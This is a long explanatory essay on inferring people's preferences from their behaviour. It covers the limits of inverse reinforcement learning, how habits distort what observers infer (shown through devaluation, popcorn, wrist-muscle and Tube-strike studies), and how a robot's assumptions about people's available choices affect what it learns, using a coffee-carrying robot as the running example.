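Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a learner with complete knowledge of someone's behaviour can't work out both their habits and their preferences without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour π, so a pair (p, R) fits the evidence whenever p(R) = π.

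Any reward can be part of a planner-reward pair that fits the policy π, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever reward it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs, which they call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | What it means for the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the person did, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The person wants nothing and carries the mug this way out of pure habit |
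| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing exactly what the person did, 0 for anything else | The person wants every detail, including the offset and the pause |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing exactly what the person did, 0 for anything else | The person hates every detail and always chooses the worst option |

Pure habit, pure preference and hatred of every detail all fit every recording perfectly, but they have conflicting implications for what a robot should do. If the person acts from pure habit, the robot has no reason to keep the coffee in the mug. If the person acts from pure preference, the robot should copy the pause as carefully as the tilt. If the person hates every detail, the robot should do anything else.

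A sensible account of the mug is that the person wants the tilt, while the offset is a habit. Variance-based inference overstates the role of preference because it treats every regularity as something the person values.

Suppose we assume nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

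### Why simplicity doesn't choose between them

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. One might expect this measure to favour a compact account, such as "wants to deliver the coffee and has a few habits", over a list of everything the person does.

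The argument against this has two steps. First, a short program can produce the behaviour from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Second, a short program can turn the behaviour into any of the three extreme pairs. For example, it can get pure habit by wrapping the behaviour in a planner that ignores rewards, or pure preference by giving a point for each action that matches the behaviour. The extreme pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

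Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't settle whether someone wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. If (p, R) fits, then so does the reward −R combined with a planner that reverses the sign of every reward it receives and then plans as p does. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so the second explanation is almost as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call. Her call fits two explanations that give her opposite goals. She may want the money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him and think, from his confident play, that his hand is better.

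Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify a great many biases. For example, it would have to include that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, can change how much they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support their claim about complexity with examples and label it a conjecture. Even if it is false, the main problem remains, because the sensible account would then be about as simple as the extreme ones and we still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

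### What the theorem leaves open

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible account and every rival account takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those in which short programs can carry out the basic steps of their argument. This seems fair, although there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

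The theorem also covers only evidence from behaviour. If an observer could see how Alice decided, and found that she had calculated the odds from the cards and ignored Bob's manner, the first explanation would seem much more likely. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would also help, but only if the observer already assumed that she was reasonably good at getting what she wanted.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a robot from predicting or copying people. All the extreme pairs predict the same behaviour, so a robot that only has to repeat a demonstration doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters when copying isn't possible or isn't good enough, as on the narrower table, where the arm can't keep its usual distance without tipping the mug.

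Economists have a similar difficulty when they predict the effects of a new policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences in economics and machine learning, gives the example of Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has changed little, so economists can't learn much from past data about how buyers would respond to a lower one. Instead, they inferred buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax and used those preferences to simulate other tax rates. Their predictions depend on the assumption that buyers were choosing sensibly.

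### What assumptions about people restore

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People often agree about what others want and when those others act irrationally, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest giving machines a minimal set of them. Later research has clarified how much particular assumptions can achieve.

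A strong one is that several experts want the same thing and pursue it in a noisily rational way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula for the rewards that would explain a single expert:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here s is a situation, a is an action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes that action in that situation. The number λ sets how random the expert's choices are, γ is the weight the expert gives to the future, and T gives the probabilities of the possible next situations, which the last term sums over. The function v gives the long-run value of being in a situation. It can be any function, and each choice of v gives a different reward that explains the same behaviour. For example, a larger reward now can make up for a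 smaller one later.

A second expert with the same reward gives a second version of the equation. If the setting or the expert's patience differs, few choices of v will satisfy both versions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts determine the reward, up to an added constant that never affects behaviour, exactly when a matrix built from the two settings has rank 2N − 1, where N is the number of situations. In this theory, two equally patient people using the same joystick at the same table count as one expert, however many recordings they make.

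Rolland and colleagues show that the reward stays ambiguous, however many experts there are, if it can depend on something nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. People can't make the sun shine, so their choices don't reveal how much they enjoy it. Villin and colleagues likewise list rewards for situations that nobody can reach among those that remain unknown. That includes the reward for moving the mug at a different speed, because the controller's speed was fixed and none of the demonstrators could change it.

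These results assume the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann leave open, so the two don't contradict each other. If everybody pauses at every table out of habit, software based on this theory will infer that they like pausing.

A weaker assumption is that each demonstrator does reasonably well, however they choose their actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The software keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set. With enough variety among demonstrators, the set can come close to the rewards an ideal demonstrator would reveal, even if no real demonstrator is close to ideal. Kim and colleagues designed the method partly because standard statistical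 methods tend to give frequent behaviour a high reward even when it isn't optimal.

This would help with the vase. If a demonstrator known to be good passes close to it, the software can discard any reward under which passing close is a serious mistake. It can't do the same for the pause, because everybody pauses. It will keep rewards that give the pause a value as well as rewards that ignore it, as long as pausing loses little reward. That is still better than a weight of 50, because the software now represents its uncertainty. But the limits on each person's shortcomings have to come from a source other than the recordings.

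Other assumptions suit people who are still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume only that a person's performance improves over time in one of two specified ways. They prove that some methods of inferring preferences have guarantees and that others can't.

A known bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example in Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from the choice which one they prefer. An optimist makes a worse decision by risking the hole to reach the larger reward, but an observer who knows about the optimism learns more about the person's preferences from it.

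Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how accurate these assumptions have to be for the three most common models of how people choose, including the noisily rational one. They found that small errors in the observed behaviour, in how much the person is assumed to value the future, or in the assumed effects of actions can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that better models of people did reduce the error in experiments by Chan and colleagues. Still, their results are a reason not to trust an inferred reward just because the model behind it is roughly right.

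If several rewards remain possible, a robot can choose the action whose worst-case loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) recommend this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, over the usual practice of picking one reward that fits and acting as if it were correct. Suppose that on the narrow table the arm has to accept a total of one unit of error, split between tilt and side offset. The penalty for each error is its weight times the error squared. Tilt has a weight of 50, and offset has a weight of either 50 or 0, depending on whether people care about it.

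| Share of the error that goes to tilt | Loss if the offset matters | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, the best choice if the offset matters | 0 | 12.5 |
| 0%, the best choice if it doesn't | 25 | 0 |
| 29%, the cautious choice | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Each loss is the extra penalty compared with the best action for that reward. The cautious choice limits the loss to 4.3 whichever reward is right, but the robot still tips a full mug to protect a distance that people may not care about. To keep the mug upright, the robot would need a reason to rule out the first reward, such as evidence that people keep that distance out of habit.

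## Habits that persist when their reason has gone

Psychologists have a test that could show whether people keep their distance from the vase out of habit. In experiments, people have repeated actions after the reason for them had gone, although researchers disagree about how easily this happens.

### How repetition narrows behaviour

A habit is a response triggered by a familiar context and guided only weakly by the current value of its outcome. It usually starts as a deliberate choice. Someone does something in a particular place, gets the result they wanted, and does it again the next time they are there. Each repetition strengthens an association in memory between the surroundings and the action, until the surroundings alone bring the action to mind. The person no longer has to weigh the options, and other ways of doing the job become harder to recall.

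In one experiment, habitual runners recognised words such as "running" faster after the name of a place where they usually ran had flashed on a screen, too briefly for them to notice. Flashing their reasons for running, such as controlling their weight, did not speed up recognition, though it did for people who were still forming the habit.

A simple model shows how repetition reduces variance. Let H be the strength of a habit, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each repetition in the same context closes 5% of the remaining gap to 1. After n repetitions,

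H = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The present value of the action doesn't appear in this formula. Now suppose that the person who steers wide of the vase blends habit and choice:

offset = H × 30 + (1 − H) × d + e

Here 30 centimetres is her habitual distance, d is the distance she would choose that day if she thought about it, and e is the small error in any movement. Her deliberate choices vary with her mood and how rushed she is, so d has a standard deviation of 8 centimetres. The standard deviation of e is 1 centimetre. The weights in the last column come from the earlier formula, with a free spread of 10 centimetres.

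| Earlier repetitions | Habit strength H | Standard deviation of her offset | Weight the robot infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.1 cm | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 4.9 cm | 2.1 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 1.1 cm | 44 |

After 60 repetitions, the weight has grown more than fiftyfold, although she cares no more about the vase than she did at the start. If somebody swaps the vase for a plastic one, she will still pass it at about 29 centimetres, even though she would now choose 10 if she thought about it.

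The numbers are invented, and real habits form at very different speeds. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254.

### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists test whether an action is a habit by changing the value of its outcome and watching whether the action changes too. Adams and Dickinson developed this test, known as outcome devaluation, with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then take it away from the lever and make the pellets less appealing, either by letting it eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses.

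The lever delivers no pellets during this last stage. If it did, the rat could taste one, find that it no longer liked it, and learn from that to stop pressing. Without pellets, the rat can press less only by combining two things it already knows, namely that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them.

De Wit and colleagues recount that rats with moderate training cut back on pressing, while rats with extensive training kept going. During training, both groups would have looked like hungry animals working for food.

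An animal that keeps pressing may have a strong habit, or it may be bad at acting on its goals, and the test doesn't distinguish the two. The difference matters a lot to psychiatrists who want to know what goes wrong in compulsive behaviour, but less to a robot learner, because either way the behaviour is a poor guide to what the animal currently values.

### Stale popcorn

Two field experiments published in 2011 applied the idea to people at a campus cinema. In the first, the experimenters told 98 people that the study was about personality and taste in films. They gave each person a bottle of water and a box of popcorn, then showed 15 minutes of trailers. Some boxes held popcorn made an hour earlier, and the rest held popcorn seven days old. Another 60 people got the same popcorn in a meeting room, where they watched music videos. Afterwards everyone rated the popcorn and reported how often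 they ate popcorn at the cinema, which was the measure of habit.

People with strong habits could tell stale popcorn from fresh, rating the fresh 3.7 and the stale 2.7 on a seven-point scale. But in the cinema they ate about 63% of the box either way. The table shows how much less people ate when the popcorn was stale, in percentage points of a box.

| Popcorn habit | Reduction in the cinema | Reduction in the meeting room |
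|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 |

The 10-point reduction for strong-habit eaters in the cinema was not statistically significant, but staleness may still have made a difference to them. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 23 points to an increase of about 4, so the true reduction could have been as large as the one in the meeting room.

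The pattern in the whole table is better evidence. In the cinema, staleness mattered less to people with stronger habits, and in the meeting room it mattered more. This interaction was barely significant (p = 0.043). More than half of it comes from people with weak habits, who reacted to staleness much more in the cinema than in the meeting room, a difference habit theory does not explain.

The second experiment is more convincing. All 89 participants sat in the cinema and ate from boxes with a handle that occupied one hand, so some ate with their usual hand and others had to use their other hand. Strong-habit eaters using their usual hand ate about 9 points more of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, which could easily be chance. Those using their other hand ate about 13 points less of the stale. The gap between these two results is 22 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 39, calculated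 from the reported standard errors. Using the other hand seems to have interrupted the habit and let people act on their dislike of the stale popcorn. It didn't change how well they remembered details of the trailers, so they probably weren't just paying more attention to their food.

The experimenters didn't assign people to have a popcorn habit, so frequent eaters may differ from others in ways the experiments didn't measure. De Wit and colleagues call the work elegant but point out that people have limited insight into their own habits. In a pilot survey for these experiments, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good. The woman who steers wide of the vase might likewise say she does it for safety.

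### A muscle that did nothing

Just as the popcorn eaters kept eating after it stopped being pleasant, people in a wrist experiment kept using a muscle after it stopped being useful. In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll held volunteers' wrists in a fixed position and recorded the electrical activity of five wrist muscles. The volunteers pushed against the support to move a cursor to one of 16 targets arranged in a circle. Software used the recordings to calculate how strongly and in which direction each muscle pulled. It could then move the cursor using muscle activity alone, so the experimenters could change a muscle's effect on the cursor without touching the arm.

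For six people, researchers set the pull of one muscle to zero, so that contracting it still took energy but no longer moved the cursor. Under Todorov and Jordan's theory, the best controller doesn't spend effort where it won't help, so the muscle should gradually have stopped contracting. Instead, its activity rose to 2.87 times the earlier level and had not fallen after 768 trials, or about an hour and a half.

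The rise makes sense if people were reusing old patterns. To reach the targets that the muscle used to help them reach, they had to push harder and in a different direction. For each direction, they used their usual mixture of muscles, including the useless one. Scaling the old mixtures up to the new forces accounted for 85% of the variation in muscle activity.

Perhaps people failed to adjust because what they saw on the screen didn't match what they felt in their wrists. To test this, de Rugy and colleagues weakened a real muscle by stretching it while an electric current made it contract. Its force fell by 15% to 72%, depending on the person. People then used the weakened muscle 80% more, whereas a controller that minimised effort would have used it only 17% more and shifted much of the work to neighbouring muscles.

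People naturally use these muscles in different proportions when they turn their forearm over, which is evidence against another explanation, that the nervous system can't control them separately. The experimenters made the cursor respond as if the forearm had turned, so a mixture the participants already knew would have worked best. All five stayed closer to the mixture that suited their arm's actual position.

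In another version, the software made one muscle's pull erratic, which made people's aim worse. After 768 trials, they still used that muscle as much as before and had increased their use of its neighbours by only about 3%.

Participants practised for only two hours, and they might have adapted over weeks. De Rugy and colleagues reply that participants quickly learned to hit the targets under the new conditions, so they could change their movements when the result depended on it, but they didn't find the most economical way of getting that result. Each experiment had only five to seven people, though the main effects were consistent across them.

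These were not strictly devaluation tests, because people wanted to hit the targets as much as ever and only one part of the movement had lost its use. That makes the wrist experiments a closer match for the mug example than the popcorn study is. The woman at the joystick still wants to deliver the coffee, and only one feature of how she does it no longer has a purpose.

Loeb (2021), in *Learning to Use Muscles*, argues that people acquire such motor habits by trial and error from infancy, and that these are good enough rather than the best possible. He compares looking for patterns in muscle activity to analyzing piano playing. A player can press any of the 88 keys independently, but a recording of one piece would contain only a few recurring combinations, and a second piece in a different key and style would add many more. Similarly, a robot that sees only one way of carrying the mug can't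 conclude that the others are unacceptable.

Motor habits can also be widespread. De Rugy and colleagues suggest that different people may use their muscles in similar ways because they have similar bodies and learned in similar circumstances. Recording more people would not correct for such habits.

### Ten identical journeys

A two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014 provided something close to a clean experiment on habits. It closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, obtained travel-card records from before, during and after the strike. On the ten working days they examined before it, 6,946 of the regular morning commuters always used the same entry and exit stations. A learner applying the variance formula to these journeys would give the commuters' choice of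 stations unlimited weight, as it did with the speed of the mug.

The strike forced many of these people to try something else. On 14 February, eight days after it ended, commuters who had changed their usual journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be making a different journey than commuters who hadn't. All the stations had reopened, so those who kept a new route presumably preferred it. One commuter in the wider records had always travelled from Richmond to St James's Park. Both stations closed, so they went from North Sheen to Waterloo instead, found it quicker and more predictable, and never returned to the old route.

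The size of the effect depends on who counts as displaced. The 5.4-point figure includes people who changed their journey during the strike for unrelated reasons, and people with good alternatives nearby may have been the most willing to change. The difference is 2.6 points if the displaced are those whose usual entry or exit station closed, and between 1.2 and 2.8 if they are those whose journeys took an unusually long or short time. Larcom and colleagues prefer the highest figure because the other definitions misclassify many people, such as those for whom only the station where they changed trains was closed.

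These numbers come from the 2015 working paper. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) still conclude that a significant fraction of commuters were not on their best route and that the strike changed behaviour lastingly. The published percentages may differ, though, because the sample may have grown. The working paper's main analysis covers 18,113 commuters, while Ormerod's *Mind the gap*, a newspaper column about the published paper, mentions nearly 100,000. London Centric later reported that around 5% of Underground commuters changed their route permanently. That is a stronger claim than the working paper's evidence supports, because the evidence ends eight days after the strike and compares displaced commuters with others.

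Some commuters may also have been willing to change but lacked information, and so chose sensibly among the routes they knew about. The Underground map shows how lines connect but distorts distances, and Larcom and colleagues found signs that the strike had a larger effect where the distortion was worse. People who had been using slower lines also seemed more likely to switch.

But they could have learned about another route by trying it. Displaced commuters saved only about 20 seconds per journey on average, but that would add up over several years. By the working paper's estimate, a commuter who weighed costs and benefits correctly would have refused to try the best alternative only if a one-day trial cost them more than £380. The published abstract makes the slightly weaker claim that the cost of searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Habit and ignorance probably reinforce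 each other, since someone who takes the same route every day never finds out what the others are like.

A robot should respond differently to a mistaken belief than to a habit. If the woman at the joystick steers wide because she thinks the arm swings more than it does, steering wide serves her aims as she understands them, and she might steer closer once she sees how steady the arm is. If she steers wide out of habit, she may already know that the arm is steady.

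The strike also shows that constancy has some value as evidence. Even by the highest estimate, the strike led only about one in twenty of the displaced commuters to switch routes. Most of the others had also tried an alternative, and nothing in the records suggests that they preferred it.

### The trouble with making habits in the laboratory

If repetition creates habits that people can't easily override, experimenters should be able to produce them. They can produce such habits in rats, although *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that even the rat result doesn't always replicate. Most attempts to produce them in people have failed.

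In the best-known successful experiment, from 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had practised for three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training strengthens habits, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment. In one of the other three, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes and counted how often people still pressed the pedal that used to protect that wrist. In the fifth experiment, people who trained for three days made more than 11,000 key presses on average, and those who trained for one day made about 2,100. The three-day group was more likely to report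 pressing without having to remember to, but when a snack lost its appeal, both groups cut back on it to a similar degree.

None of the five experiments found that more training made people less sensitive to the outcome. De Wit and colleagues caution that longer training, or training spread over more days, might still have had that effect. Three days is short compared with the 66 days people took in the diary study.

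Two larger attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of extra training. But in both, most participants kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on, even after a single day of practice. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away and may have been saving it for later, or they may have been pressing out of boredom. To rule this out, the experimenters replaced the snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes lose the participant money instead of earning it. Of 107 students, 71 clearly reduced their presses for the losing outcome. The other 36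 adjusted less, but most still shifted in the right direction.

Again, more practice did not produce more habit. Of the students with three days of training, 77% fell into the group that adjusted clearly, compared with 56% of those with one day. Students who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies, they found the same connection between weak devaluation and apparent habit. The researchers hadn't planned these last analyses, so the findings are less secure than the main result, but they make it hard to accept that one day of key-pressing creates a strong habit.

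A different test, contingency degradation, hasn't helped. The experimenter keeps the reward just as attractive but arranges for the action to prevent it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report this failure in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

Attempts to induce habits have had some success outside the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile game that people played in their daily lives, in which longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to keep acting on their goals, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards, so repetition is evidently not the only thing that matters.

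Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which the same participants made habitual responses when they had to react very quickly and goal-directed ones when they had longer to prepare. On this account, the habit is still there when people have longer, but they can suppress it because they have time to think.

These findings count against the idea that a few days of practice make people act automatically, but they are less reassuring in the vase example. Participants in a devaluation experiment have just learned that an outcome has lost its value, and carrying on is pointless or even costs them money, so they have a reason to override any habit. The woman at the joystick has no such reason, because her wide path delivers the coffee as well as a narrower one would and nobody has told her that anything has changed. Even if she could drop the habit at once, her recordings would still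 show a nearly constant offset.

She may also have been steering this way for years, and a habit that old may be harder to change than any an experimenter can create in a week. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* mentions a method in which people plan how they will respond to a particular cue. The method disrupted an association that people had learned over five days in a laboratory, but it didn't break their smoking habits.

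### Why an old habit may still be worth keeping

People usually form habits by repeating what worked, so a habit is partly a record of past success. De Rugy and colleagues argue that habitual patterns of muscle use tend to work well under the conditions people regularly meet. These patterns work badly when an experimenter disables a muscle, but that almost never happens outside a laboratory. Keeping a habit also frees a person's attention for other things.

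Suppose the woman learned to operate the arm when its joystick was loose and the gripper sometimes lurched sideways. A margin of 30 centimetres made sense then. Somebody has since repaired the joystick, and 10 centimetres would now be enough, but nothing has ever gone wrong at 30, so she has never had to reconsider.

Her habit is good evidence that 30 centimetres is safe, because she would probably have changed the distance if she kept hitting the vase. It is much weaker evidence that 20 centimetres would be worse, since she may not have tried 20 for years. A robot can therefore learn a reasonable distance from her demonstrations without learning how much departing from it would matter.

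The habit's only remaining advantage is that it saves her attention. The robot has to calculate its path in any case, so it would gain nothing from copying the habit.

### How much weight the vase deserves

The offset can be a habit and still matter, just as most people lock the front door out of habit and also care that it is locked. But if habit would have kept the offset constant whether or not it mattered, the probability that it matters returns to the 0.2 assumed before anyone looked at the recordings.

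The robot can turn this probability into a weight. Suppose the offset has a true weight of 50 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for an error is proportional to the weight, so to minimize the average penalty, the robot should set the offset's weight to 50 times the probability that it matters. The results below are for the narrow table, where tilt has a weight of 50 and the arm has to divide one unit of error between tilt and offset.

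| What the robot takes the constant offset to mean | Probability that it matters | Weight | Share of the error that tips the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| She must care about it | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| It is a habit that probably began for a good reason | 0.3 | 15 | 23% |
| It is a habit, and its origin is unknown | 0.2 | 10 | 17% |
| It is a habit, and she would gladly pass closer | 0.02 | 1 | 2% |

The 0.3 is a guess at how much credit a habit deserves for having once been useful. Recognising the habit removes more than half of the unnecessary tipping, but removing nearly all of it takes evidence about what she would willingly give up. A devaluation test, such as replacing the vase with an unbreakable one, could show that she steers wide out of habit, but not how close she would be happy to pass a real vase.

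## Regularities imposed by tools, interfaces and bodies

The woman who steers wide of the vase could have passed closer, but the people using the joystick could not have changed the mug's speed. A learner can allow for this difference only if it considers the actions people could have taken as well as the ones they took.

### The options in the denominator

A demonstrator's choice set is the set of behaviours they could actually have produced. It depends on the tool, the robot, the room and the person's own skill. In the noisily rational model the choice set belongs in the denominator, which the earlier derivation left out by using a proportionality sign:

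P(x) = exp(−b·w·(x − m)²) / Σ exp(−b·w·(x′ − m)²)

The sum runs over every value x′ in the choice set, and the other symbols are defined as before. A recorded value is evidence of a preference only to the extent that the person could have chosen other values that a different preference would have favoured.

If the controller allows only one speed, the sum in the denominator has a single term, equal to the numerator, so P(x) is 1 for every weight w and every preferred speed m. People who like the speed, hate it or have never thought about it would all produce the same recordings. The probability that speed matters therefore stays at the initial 0.2, even after a thousand demonstrations.

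Suppose the learner wrongly assumes that people could choose among five speeds. A person who didn't care would pick the recorded speed with probability 0.2, and a person who strongly preferred it might pick it with probability 0.9. Each recording then multiplies the learner's odds of a strong preference over indifference by 4.5, and ten recordings multiply them by about 3.4 million.

The same mistake produced the unlimited weight for speed in the earlier table. The engineers had estimated the free spread for an arm that could move at any speed. With this controller, speed has no free spread either, so the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. It should be undefined, because the recordings contain no evidence about how much speed matters.

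Many tools restrict people only partly. If the controller had a slow and a fast setting and everybody used the slow one, the recordings would be good evidence that people prefer slow to fast, but they wouldn't show whether people would prefer a speed in between.

### Spilling coffee by joystick

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider someone who uses a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry coffee upright. Even this person's best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee, though an expert could keep the cup nearly vertical. A robot that assumes the person could have carried the cup perfectly will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee.

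An invented example shows how much depends on the assumed choice set. Suppose the robot considers only two aims, keeping the coffee in the cup and spilling it, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The reward changes by 1 between spilling nothing and spilling everything, and b is 5. The person can actually spill only 75% or 100% of the coffee, and they spill 75%.

| Spills the robot thinks were possible | Chance of a 75% spill if they want it upright | Chance if they want to spill | What the robot infers |
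|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 0.017 | 0.20 | About 12 to 1 that they want to spill |
| 75 or 100%, which is correct | 0.78 | 0.22 | About 3.5 to 1 that they want it upright |
| 75% only | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 0, 25, 50 or 75% | 0.017 | 0.72 | Over 40 to 1 that they want to spill |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for people who always pick the best option open to them. When a robot assumes that a person could have chosen another option, it rules out every reward that would have favoured that option over the demonstration. If it overestimates the person's abilities, it can therefore rule out the true reward and become certain of a wrong one. Underestimating them never rules out the true reward, because the best of the options actually open to the person is also the best of any smaller set that includes it. At worst, the robot has nothing to compare the demonstration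 with and learns nothing.

Watching people for longer is unlikely to show the robot their full choice sets, because they are trying to show good behaviour and seldom demonstrate the poor options. Suppose someone can either tilt the mug or flip it over completely, with a reward of 1 for tilting and 0 for flipping. If b is 5, they flip it in about 0.7% of demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that the chance of seeing even one flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%, so the robot will probably never see the alternative that makes a tilted mug look like a good effort.

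Their software therefore generates the alternatives by altering each demonstration. It makes a noisier version, one with fewer joystick commands, and one in which the commands change less often. It treats these versions as things the person could have done, and compares the real demonstration only with them and with the other demonstrations.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested this method on simulated people with various limitations. One could see only a short way ahead while steering around lava, and another had to guide three cars through an obstacle course but could control only one at a time. The method recovered what these people wanted from their flawed attempts, whereas a standard learner built on the assumption that they could do anything became overconfident.

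In one study, ten students used a joystick with two directions of movement to control a robot arm with seven joints. They had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker while the software added noise to the arm's motion, and carry coffee while every sideways movement also tilted the cup. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The standard learner copied their mistakes. The new method estimated the true reward weights more accurately, produced better movements and received higher ratings from the students. The experimenters had built severe handicaps into each task, so the benefit would probably be smaller with an ordinary joystick and a practised user.

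The method is also biased, because it compares people mostly with clumsier versions of themselves, which makes almost anything they do look deliberate. A skilled person who didn't care about tilt would still tilt the mug less than the clumsy alternatives, and a noisily rational learner would take that as a sign that they cared.

How the software creates the alternatives affects what the learner infers about the mug's speed. If the software distorts the recorded path directly, some alternatives will move at speeds the controller does not allow, and the learner will again treat the real speed as the demonstrator's choice. If it alters the joystick commands and runs them through the controller, every alternative has the same speed, so the weight on speed stays undetermined.

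### Which mistakes do most harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives an example in which attention, rather than a tool, narrows the options a person chooses from. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

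Freedman and colleagues compared different errors by simulating people crossing four grids that contained lava, with a reward of 2 for reaching the goal. They gave each simulated person a random choice set and had the robot assume a different one. They then measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set. The table shows the average regret over 24 cases of each kind, where "best option" means the best behaviour in either set.

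| The robot's error about the choice set | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds impossible options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds impossible options | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The values 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other, while the person's choice stays the same. A negative value means the mistaken robot happened to do better than the informed one.

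The worst case by far occurs when the best option is unavailable to the person and the robot makes both errors. The robot can then assume a set of options in which the demonstration is the worst choice, and infer the opposite of what the person wants. This happens in the last row of the table for the coffee example, where the robot assumes the person could have carried the cup without spilling and leaves out the possibility of spilling everything. Such failures are uncommon, and the median regret was zero for every kind of error, but the largest single loss was 24.7, more than twelve times the reward for reaching the goal.

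Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because this makes the robot less likely to leave out something the person could have done, but Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. Small sets tended to make Freedman and colleagues' robots overconfident, whereas they made Jonnavittula and Losey's too cautious. The proof that small sets lead to caution assumes that people never choose a worse option, while Freedman and colleagues' robots allowed for such lapses. Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations also allowed for them, but gave people systematic handicaps instead of random choice sets.

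For tools, the case for a small set of options seems stronger. A tool often blocks the best option, and adding impossible options then led to an average loss of 0.23, while only leaving out real options led to a loss of 0.04. Making sure that a small set contains nothing impossible takes guesswork when the limits come from a person's skill or attention, but an engineer can usually look up which speeds and directions a controller allows.

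### What the device adds to a recording

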